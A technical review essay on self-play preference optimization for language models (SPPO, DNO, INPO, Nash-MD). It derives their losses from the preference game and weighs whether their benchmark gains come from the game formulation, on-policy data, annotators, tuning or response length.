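# Do the gains of self-play preference optimization come from the game formulation or from online data?

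## The claim, its rival explanations and how to tell them apart

Preference optimization is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards responses that people prefer. The standard methods assume that each response has a single quality score and that people tend to prefer the higher-scoring response. Since 2023 several research groups have dropped that assumption and treated the problem as a two-player game. The model competes with its own responses, and training aims for a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

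Developers of these self-play methods report higher benchmark scores than standard preference training gives. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in 2024 and 2025 on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which newer models have since overtaken. But besides changing the training goal, self-play methods train on fresh samples from the current model, often with labels from a different preference model, and the resulting models often write longer answers. Each of these differences could raise scores even if the game formulation had no effect.

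### From comparisons to the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which has three steps and starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good example responses. First, the model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and an annotator marks the better one. The annotator may be a person, but in most work on self-play it is another model.

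Next the developer fits a reward model, which assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. Because each score is a single number, this model rules out intransitive preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time.

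In the third step the developer optimizes the policy $\pi$, which is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in them.

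Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) merges the last two steps. The objective above has a known solution, in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

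$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training widens the gap between the policy's implied scores for the two responses, with most weight on pairs where the rejected response scores higher. DPO needs no separate reward model, but its loss still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

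### Offline, iterative and online training

The DPO loss can be applied to preference pairs from any source. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs collected before training, often with responses by other models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish two mismatches that can follow. The responses in the dataset may differ from the model's own when training starts, and the gap then grows as training changes the model.

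In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes new responses, the annotator labels them, and the developer trains on the new pairs. The next round starts from the resulting checkpoint. Online DPO repeats this cycle at every batch. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) place these methods on one scale. A copy of the model writes the responses, and $s$ is the number of training updates between refreshes of that copy. Online DPO has $s=1$, and offline DPO never refreshes the copy. Even their offline runs use responses from the starting model, which removes the first of the two mismatches but leaves the second.

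On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. *BPO* (2024), which proposes an online training method, applies the term only to methods that sample from that model throughout training. A looser definition also includes samples from the checkpoint at the start of the current round. Self-play methods that work in rounds are on-policy only in this looser sense.

None of this involves a game. A developer can move from offline to online DPO with the loss, the prompts and the annotator unchanged.

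### The preference game and the Nash policy

A preference function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, require only that the probabilities in the two directions sum to one. No score need lie behind them. Averaging over prompts and responses extends the function to whole policies:

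$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

This quantity defines a game. One player chooses $\pi$ and receives $P(\pi\succ\pi')$, while the other chooses $\pi'$ and receives the remainder. Training then seeks

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

No player can guarantee a win probability above one half, because the opponent can always choose the same policy. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some policy $\pi^*$ guarantees one half, so $P(\pi^*\succ\pi)\ge\tfrac12$ for every $\pi$. This policy is called the Nash policy, von Neumann winner or minimax winner. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) states the aim as minimizing the duality gap, which measures how much the best opposing policy could still gain.

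If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the top-scoring response beats or ties every other. Always giving that response maximizes the reward and is also a Nash policy, so the game formulation changes nothing. Munos and colleagues point out that maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even under a perfect Bradley-Terry fit. This only happens if something, such as a KL penalty, stops the policy from always giving the top response. For example, one policy might always give a response with score 1, while another gives a response with score 10 a fifth of the time and one with score 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but the first wins about 58% of comparisons. Optimizing win rates could therefore help even when preferences contain no cycles. Such a gain would not support the argument from intransitivity, and it would not strictly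 require a game, because a developer can also maximize the win rate against a fixed opponent.

Both players in the game face the same problem, so one model can play both sides. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, SPPO, in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, an annotator compares them, and training shifts probability towards those that win more often. This data loop does not depend on deriving the loss from the game, and iterative DPO uses it too.

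### Three benchmarks

Papers on self-play mostly report results on three benchmarks, each of which uses a language model as the judge. The judge plays the same role in evaluation that the annotator plays during training.

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates the probability that the evaluated model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The length-controlled (LC) win rate is a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

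Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user queries, with pairwise judging as in AlpacaEval. Its developers claim that it separates models better than other such benchmarks and agrees more closely with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models.

MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as writing, role-play, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scores each answer on its own, without comparing it to another response.

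### The claim and its premises

Wu and colleagues observe that methods built on the Bradley-Terry model cannot capture intransitivity in human preferences, and they argue that working directly with preference probabilities should reflect those preferences better. In their experiments, SPPO raised the LC win rate of two models by more than 11 points each. Together, the motivation and the result suggest the claim that self-play methods score higher because they do not assume transitive preferences.

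For that to be true, the preferences used in training must contain cycles. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on inconsistency in human choices, but evidence about people doesn't establish that a model's labels contain cycles. PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter pairwise preference model that supplies SPPO's labels, can produce cycles because nothing forces its relative scores to add up consistently across three responses, whereas an annotator that gives each response one score cannot. Whether PairRM often produces them has to be tested.

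The algorithm must also exploit the cycles. In a cyclic game the best response depends on what the opponent plays, so the training signal has to change as the opponent changes. A procedure that reduces the comparisons to one ranking, or stops after very few rounds, may lose most of what a general preference function could express.

The benchmark must also detect the benefit, and AlpacaEval 2.0 may not. A Nash policy promises at least an even result against every opponent, whereas AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against a single fixed one. In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash strategy is to mix the three moves equally, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while paper wins every time. A higher AlpacaEval score is therefore rather indirect evidence of progress towards a Nash policy.

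### Rival causes and the comparisons that isolate them

Other researchers link the same methods to on-policy data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists several game-based methods alongside iterative DPO as ways of learning from on-policy data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) cites the original paper on Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), another game-based method, among its evidence that on-policy sampling improves DPO. Both readings are possible because the methods overlap so much. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe the practical version of DNO as iterative, on-policy DPO with a different way of building pairs.

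The most obvious rival explanation is on-policy data, which was paired with the game formulation before either was applied to language models. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that theorists of dueling bandits (a simpler problem of learning from pairwise comparisons) already aimed for the von Neumann winner, and that in their setting the labels arrive during learning. Comparing a self-play method with offline DPO changes both the objective and the data source, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

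The methods being compared may also use different annotators. Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Munos's group that models that predict pairwise preferences directly are more accurate than models that derive them from Bradley-Terry scores. Better labels would help DPO as well, so if the baseline doesn't get the same labels, the gain from better labels should be credited to the annotator rather than the game formulation. Studies of online data have the same problem. Guo and colleagues trained their offline models on human preferences and their online models on the judgements of a large language model.

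Gold responses, which come from a stronger teacher model, are a third source of improvement. In DNO, the teacher answers each prompt, and its response is added to the trained model's own candidates. When the teacher's response is preferred, the trained model learns partly by imitating it, regardless of the theory used to derive the loss.

The loss can matter for reasons unrelated to preference cycles. Wu and colleagues attribute part of SPPO's advantage to its effect on probabilities. They argue that the DPO loss requires only a gap between the probabilities of two responses, while SPPO's loss raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. They make the same argument against Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which does not assume a Bradley-Terry score. Methods also differ in regularization, since some keep the reference policy fixed and others reset it each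 round.

Tuning is another possible explanation. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, a factor of ten apart, and found differences of 5 to 10 points in win rate against an older version of GPT-4. Many of the gaps between published methods are no larger than that, and a baseline with a poorly chosen learning rate can make any new method look good. Longer responses can also make a method look better, because judges tend to favour them.

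| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy data | One loss trained offline, in rounds and online | Prompts, annotator, reference policy |
| Annotator | One algorithm with two different annotators | Prompts, candidate responses, loss |
| Gold responses | Candidates with and without the teacher's response | Annotator, loss, number of pairs |
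| Loss | Game-derived loss against DPO loss | Sampling schedule, annotator, pair selection, reference policy |
| Regularizer | Fixed against reset reference policy | Loss, data, annotator |
| Tuning | Each method at its best setting, over several random seeds | Search budget, rule for choosing a checkpoint |
| Length | Win rates at matched response length | Judge, opponent, prompts |
| Intransitive preferences | Game-derived loss against DPO loss, under annotators with and without cycles | Everything else, including annotator accuracy |

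Published work comes closest to the comparison in the row on the loss. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes SPPO's iterative DPO baseline as replacing the loss and leaving the other components unchanged. If the new loss wins such a comparison, on-policy data can't be the whole explanation, since both methods use them. But the result doesn't show which part of the new loss produced the gain.

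Testing whether intransitivity explains the game-derived loss's lead over the other loss takes four runs. Each loss is used once with an annotator whose preferences contain cycles and once with a scalar reward model, which cannot produce cycles. If it does, the lead should be larger with the annotator. If the lead is just as large with the reward model, something other than cycles produced it.

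## From the game to the training loss

Comparing a game-derived loss with the DPO loss is informative only if the two differ, and how much they differ varies by method. SPPO, DNO and INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization) start from the same rule for improving a policy in a two-player game. They differ in how they turn that rule into a loss that can be computed from a few sampled responses, and in DNO's experiments that loss is the DPO loss.

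### One policy on both sides of the game

A common way to solve a two-player game is to let two learners play it repeatedly, each adjusting to the other. In the preference game, two learners that start from the same policy and follow the same update rule stay identical, so the developer can train just one.

In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy and colleagues (2024) built an algorithm on this reduction. They define a response's reward as its expected win rate against the current policy's own responses. They tested the algorithm on robotic tasks and games. Wu and colleagues independently developed SPPO for language models. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the algorithm from Swamy's group as its main inspiration.

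Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of round $t$. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the win rate of a response $y$ against that policy is

$$P(y\succ\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],$$

and the policy for the next round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big)}{Z_t}.$$

This is the multiplicative-weights update, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed for repeated games in 1999. It shifts probability towards responses with high win rates. The constant $\eta$ sets the step size, and $Z_t$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

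Suppose a policy gives response A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If each response ties with itself, the win rates against the policy are 55% for A, 35% for B and 60% for C. With $\eta=1$, one update moves the probabilities to about 52%, 26% and 22%. C's probability grows by the largest factor because C beats the policy's most frequent response. C's win rate will fall if later updates make A rare, whereas a fixed reward would give C the same score in every round.

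The update is also the exact solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi\succ\pi_t)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\big).$$

This is the standard KL-penalized objective with the win rate as the reward, the current policy as the reference policy and $\beta=1/\eta$. Each round is therefore ordinary reward maximization. The game makes a difference only between rounds, when the developer recomputes the win rates against the new policy.

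Rosset and colleagues use this form to show that an exact update always produces a policy that beats its predecessor:

$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t\big).$$

In the example, the new policy wins about 51% of comparisons with the old one, but this doesn't guarantee that it is closer to the Nash policy. When preferences are cyclic, a sequence of policies can keep returning to earlier ones even though each policy beats the one before it.

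### SPPO: a constant in place of the normalizer

Taking logarithms of the update gives the change that each response's log-probability should undergo:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)-\log Z_t.$$

The obstacle is $Z_t$, which is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$ and estimate the win rate from $K$ sampled responses. SPPO then minimizes the squared error

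$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\eta\Big(\widehat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2\right].$$

The target is to make a response more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons, less likely if it wins fewer than half, and equally likely as before if it wins exactly half.

The constant depends on an assumption about preferences. Wu and colleagues show that $\eta/2$ is correct in the limit of many samples if every pairwise preference is the outcome of a fair coin toss. If the responses instead have a strict ranking, the correct value is $\log\frac{e^\eta-1}{\eta}$. The two values are close when $\eta=1$ (0.50 and 0.54), but the experiments use $\eta=1{,}000$, which gives 500 and about 993. Under a strict ranking, a response in the middle of the ranking should therefore lose almost all its probability, whereas SPPO's target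 leaves its probability unchanged. Wu and colleagues chose $\eta/2$ partly because intransitive human preferences had motivated their work, and they suggest that developers could also tune the constant.

With $\eta$ this large and $K=5$, a response that beats the other four outright has a target log-ratio of 400, since its estimated win rate is 0.9 (it ties with itself). Reaching that target means multiplying the response's probability by $e^{400}$, which is impossible unless the probability starts below $e^{-400}$. Training on responses of ordinary length is unlikely to come near the target, so in practice it sets the direction and strength of the update more than a value for the policy to reach.

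The loss can also be derived without a game. Wu and colleagues show that its gradient matches that of a policy-gradient method, the standard way to raise expected reward by making rewarded outputs more likely. The reward is the win rate against the current policy, and the constant 1/2 is the baseline, which is subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. They call SPPO "semi-online" because it samples responses at the start of each round rather than at every gradient step.

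### DNO and INPO: cancelling the normalizer

Rosset and colleagues avoid $Z_t$ by subtracting one response's equation from another's, the same step that removes the prompt-dependent term in DPO. With $\beta=1/\eta$, define the gap between the scores that the policy implies for two responses as

$$d=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}.$$

After an exact update, $d$ equals the difference between the two win rates. DNO fits the gap to that difference with a cross-entropy loss:

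$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DNO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[z\log\sigma(d)+(1-z)\log\sigma(-d)\big],\qquad z=\sigma\big(P(y_1\succ\pi_t)-P(y_2\succ\pi_t)\big).$$

Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the target $z$ lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. The loss on a pair is lowest when the gap equals the win-rate difference, which is at most 1. DPO in effect sets $z=1$ whenever $y_1$ is the winner, and its loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens.

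Both losses need an estimate of each response's win rate, which takes many comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, remove that requirement. They also change the game by charging each player a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for departing from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Adapted to the notation used here, their update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\; m_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)\big),\qquad m_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}.$$

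The policy $m_t$ is a geometric mixture, a blend of the fixed reference policy and the current policy. Staying close to the current policy keeps the updates stable, and staying close to the fixed one limits reward hacking, which means gaining score by exploiting the annotator's flaws. The INPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{INPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\log\frac{m_t(y_w)}{m_t(y_l)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

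The loss no longer uses win rates, only which response won each comparison. This works because the opponent $y'$ is drawn at random from $\pi_t$, so the outcome of one comparison is an unbiased estimate of the win rate against $\pi_t$. Averaged over many pairs, the loss differs from the version with true win rates only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

Zhang and colleagues call independent sampling from $\pi_t$ crucial for this equivalence, but in their experiments they generate eight responses per prompt, run a tournament, and train on the overall winner and loser. Those two responses are no longer independent samples from $\pi_t$, so the proof doesn't cover the training pairs.

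INPO uses the Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) loss with $\beta$ rescaled and a blended reference policy. Setting $\tau=0$ gives IPO run in rounds, each with fresh pairs and the reference policy reset to the current policy.

### Nash-MD and online IPO

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), solves the same penalized game with a different opponent. Its update starts from the mixture $m_t$, as INPO's does, but it also measures win rates against the mixture:

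$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\; m_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ m_t)\big).$$

The model therefore competes against a version of itself that is closer to the reference policy. Sampling from this mixture exactly is difficult because it requires a sum over all possible responses. Munos and colleagues approximate it by mixing the model with the reference policy one token at a time.

IPO itself began as an offline method. If its training pairs come from some policy $\mu$, the minimum of its loss is

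$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y\succ\mu)/\tau\big),$$

which is the best reply to $\mu$ under the KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, $\mu$ never changes, and training solves a problem against a fixed opponent.

When the pairs come from the policy being trained, so that $\mu=\pi$, training can only settle at a policy that is the best reply to itself, which is by definition the Nash policy of the penalized game. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello et al., 2024) established this result. Zhang and colleagues accept the equivalence but point out that Calandriello and colleagues minimized the objective with a policy-gradient method, and that it is unclear how well such a method finds the minimum.

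This result means that, for IPO, switching to online data and switching to the game are the same change. The developer keeps the loss but replaces stored pairs with fresh ones, which turns a problem with a fixed opponent into a game. If online IPO then scores higher than offline IPO, the comparison cannot show whether the gain came from the game or the online data.

### Why the game brings online data with it

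In every update above, the win rate depends on a policy that changes during training. Computing it requires both an annotator that can compare any two responses and samples from the opponent, which in self-play is the current model. A developer who stops sampling also stops updating the opponent. An experiment that compares training with and without the game, each on online and offline data, therefore cannot properly test the game with offline data.

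The responses that receive the training signal do not always have to come from the current policy. Rosset and colleagues note that DNO's regression target is the same whichever policy generated $y_1$ and $y_2$, although the choice affects how much data training needs. Those responses could come from a stored dataset or a teacher model, as long as the developer measures their win rates against fresh samples. But INPO's shortcut requires both responses to come from the current policy.

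Online data do not require a game-derived loss, and the DPO loss on fresh pairs comes surprisingly close to one. Suppose that both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\pi_t$, and let $s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ be the score that the policy implies. Provided the loss has a finite minimum and the model is flexible enough to reach it, setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response,

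$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[\sigma\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)\big]=P(y\succ\pi_t).$$

The left side rises with $s(y)$, so the fitted scores rank responses by their win rate against the current policy. This doesn't require a Bradley-Terry assumption. In the example with A, B and C, DPO would rank C above A and A above B, just as the multiplicative-weights update does. When the policy changes, the next round's pairs produce new win rates and a new ranking. Offline DPO ranks responses by their win rate against the policy that generated the dataset, so its ranking never changes.

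The two methods still change the probabilities by different amounts, and the calculation fails when a developer pairs the best and worst of several responses. It also doesn't prove convergence, and Wu and colleagues stress that iterative DPO has not been proven to reach the Nash policy. But the calculation shows that a cyclic preference function doesn't by itself put iterative DPO at a disadvantage in any given round. Both methods keep up with the cycle by resampling.

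### What is left in practice

In theory, DNO uses a soft target $z$, which requires accurate win rates. Rosset and colleagues consider those unrealistic to obtain, so the practical version ranks a few samples, keeps pairs with a large quality margin, and sets the target to 1. The loss is then the DPO loss with the current policy as reference. They justify this target by arguing that multiplying the rewards and $\beta$ by the same constant leaves the ideal update unchanged while moving $z$ towards 1. A larger constant also increases the amount of data the theory requires, so they keep only pairs with large margins.

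Rosset and colleagues acknowledge the result, writing that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference function. They also maintain that the general DNO framework is broader than DPO because it allows other sampling schemes and a penalized game. But only the practical version matters for interpreting their scores. In that version, the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo, scores a prompt's candidates side by side on a six-point scale, so the preferences used in the loss cannot form a cycle among those candidates.

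| Method | Loss | Reference policy in the loss | Opponent | How the labels arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Logistic, on the gap between two responses | Fixed or reset each round | Current policy | One pair, often the best and worst of several samples |
| DNO, practical version | The same as DPO | Reset each round | Current policy, plus a teacher's response | Large-margin pairs from five samples and one teacher response |
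| SPPO | Squared, with a separate target for each response | Reset each round | Current policy | Average win rates over five samples, of which the best and worst enter training |
| INPO | Squared, on the gap between two responses | Mixture of fixed and current policy | Current policy | Winner and loser of a tournament among eight samples |
| Nash-MD | None on pairs; the win rate serves as a reward | Mixture of fixed and current policy | The same mixture | Comparisons with samples from an approximate mixture |

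A game-derived method can thus still differ from iterative DPO in its regression target, reference policy, opponent, and number of samples used to estimate each win rate. Developers can also reset the reference policy in iterative DPO, so this difference is not specific to game-derived methods. Nash-MD differs from the other methods in its opponent, but SPPO and INPO compare the current policy's samples with one another, as iterative DPO does.

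Wu and colleagues tested how much the number of samples used to estimate win rates matters. In both versions of the test, the model wrote five responses, and PairRM, a pairwise preference model, picked the best and worst. One version estimated each win rate from all five responses, and the other used only the two picked. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 28.5% with five samples and 28.3% with two. Without length control the gap was wider, 31.0% against 28.2%, but the five-sample model's responses were also about 10% longer.

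When the win rate is estimated from only two responses, the loss uses a single pairwise probability and no information about how either response compares with the other three. SPPO's length-controlled score barely fell with this change. This is some evidence that richer win rates, through which a cycle could affect the targets, are not what drives the method's results. The evidence is limited because all five responses were still used to choose the training pair.

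### Are the objectives the same as DPO's?

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, makes the much broader claim that SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO and DNO all reduce to DPO. His algorithm, Opal, rewrites a preference loss in terms of a margin, the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. Methods may add a term to each response's score, multiply the margin by a weight, or pass it through an increasing function such as the logistic. If the added terms are score differences and the weights depend only on the prompt, Opal reduces the loss to a standard form. Losses with the same standard form count as equivalent. Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods and found ten in one equivalence class, including DPO and these four. He concludes that switching from DPO to SPPO changes the derivation but not the optimization target.

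Wu and colleagues' own notation allows a direct check. Let $a$ be the scaled log-ratio of the winner and $b$ that of the loser:

$$a=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)},\qquad b=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

If the annotator only reports which response won, the losses on one pair are

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(a-b),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\big[(a-b)-1\big]^2,\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\big(a-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(b+\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

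| Point $(a,b)$ | Gap $a-b$ | DPO loss | SPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.313 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.313 | 2 |

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it has the same value at these two points. SPPO's loss is at its minimum at one of them and well above it at the other. No function of the margin alone can do this, so the losses are not algebraically equivalent. Gaikwad reaches the opposite conclusion because he writes SPPO as a margin loss from the start, which removes its dependence on anything other than the margin.

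Expanding the squares shows exactly what that feature is:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}}=\tfrac12\big[(a-b)-1\big]^2+\tfrac12\,(a+b)^2.$$

SPPO's loss is half the IPO loss plus a penalty on the sum of the two log-ratios. The penalty discourages the policy from raising or lowering the probabilities of both responses together. It arises because Wu and colleagues approximated the normalizer with a constant, whereas the other methods cancel it. The penalty is unrelated to preference cycles, so it could help training even if every preference fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

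Gaikwad's classification of the other methods is uneven. INPO has a squared loss on the gap, as IPO does, yet Gaikwad groups INPO with DPO and puts IPO in a separate class. The claim about DNO is correct for the practical version, but Rosset and colleagues had already made it. Opal's test for intransitivity is narrower than its name suggests. It checks whether the margins in the loss come from one score per response, which is true of any margin between a policy's log-ratios. It doesn't check whether the annotator's preferences contain cycles.

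Gaikwad formally defines two objectives as equivalent if they produce the same preference ordering and the same optimal decisions given unlimited data, which is a weaker condition than having the same loss. He concedes that equivalent objectives can have gradients of different size, so training can end at different parameters. Much of what a benchmark comparison measures could come from these differences, since a few rounds of training on a few tens of thousands of prompts end far from the optimum. In his appendix, he also asserts that the gradients of equivalent objectives always share the same sign. The point (1.5, 0.5) is a counterexample, because a step that reduces the DPO loss there makes the winner more likely, while a step that reduces SPPO's loss makes it less likely.

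Gaikwad is still nearly right when $a$ and $b$ are small. When a round starts with the current policy as the reference policy, both are zero. The gradients of the two losses above then point in the same direction, and SPPO's is exactly twice as large, a difference that adjusting the learning rate can offset. The gradients diverge only as $a$ and $b$ grow. With SPPO's setting of $\beta=0.001$, even a log-ratio of 50 gives a value of just 0.05, so the two losses may behave alike for much of a round.

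That only holds if DPO runs with the same $\beta$. Rosset and colleagues used 0.05 or 0.1 in most of their experiments. At 0.1, the same log-ratio gives $a=5$, and the DPO gradient is then close to zero if the loser's probability hasn't changed. A comparison between SPPO and DPO can depend as much on $\beta$ as on the loss. SPPO also differs from DPO because its actual targets use soft win rates, which give clear wins more weight than narrow ones from the first step.

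### Average and final policies

Convergence theorems for these methods often describe a policy that nobody evaluates. Wu and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and a suitably small $\eta$, the duality gap of the average of all policies over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Using that average would mean keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each response, but the headline SPPO scores come from the third and last round. DNO's guarantee is also for the average, which Rosset and colleagues call unrealistic to deploy, and their practical algorithm returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

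The distinction matters most when preferences are cyclic. In the example with A, B and C, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. One multiplicative-weights update produces a policy that beats the old one but is further from this equal mixture, with the KL divergence of the policy from the mixture rising from 0.070 to 0.075. In this game the same thing happens at every update, whatever the step size, unless the policy is already at the equal mixture. The policies spiral away from the mixture, and only their average can settle near it. A final checkpoint can therefore beat all its recent predecessors while being further than they are from the Nash policy.

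A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy can stop the spiral. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy converges for Nash-MD, and Zhang and colleagues prove the same for INPO, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Zhang's theorem assumes exact win rates, and it depends on the penalty, so it gives no guarantee when $\tau=0$. Its bound is also too loose to be informative about the experiments, which last three rounds. With $\tau=0.1$, the theorem only ensures that the KL divergence between the Nash policy and the policy after three updates is below a bound of at least 640. Even a divergence of 5 allows one policy to give some responses well over a hundred times the probability that the other does.

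## What on-policy data achieves without a game

The convergence theorems don't show how much of a self-play method's score comes from sampling new responses as the model changes. Several groups have measured this by training two models with the same loss, one on stored responses and the other on fresh ones. Their results set the baseline for self-play methods, because the contribution of a game-derived loss is only what it adds to the gain from fresh sampling.

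The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that the online method of Guo and colleagues works with the DPO loss, the IPO loss or a similar one. But Guo and colleagues also changed the annotator between offline and online training, so a higher online score could come from the new labels as well as the new responses.

### One set of labels, used offline and online

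Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed this difference by basing online and offline training on the same labels. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On each dataset they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, treated its preferences as the truth, and used it to relabel every pair.

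Tang and colleagues trained an offline and an online policy, each with 770 million parameters, from the same fine-tuned model with the IPO loss. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, they first fitted a smaller preference model, the proxy, to the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, and they used the proxy to label the preferred one. Online training therefore had no extra preference information, since the proxy's preference data came only from the offline pairs.

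The golden model was also the judge, comparing each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, a policy trained online with the golden model as annotator.

Too much preference training can make a model worse, so comparing models at a single checkpoint may mislead. Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in the proxy or quirks of the finite dataset. At the same divergence, online policies generally won more often than offline ones, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

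Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap between the online and offline methods. Tang and colleagues ran the online method with a single configuration, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization data. For the offline method, they pooled results from several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths.

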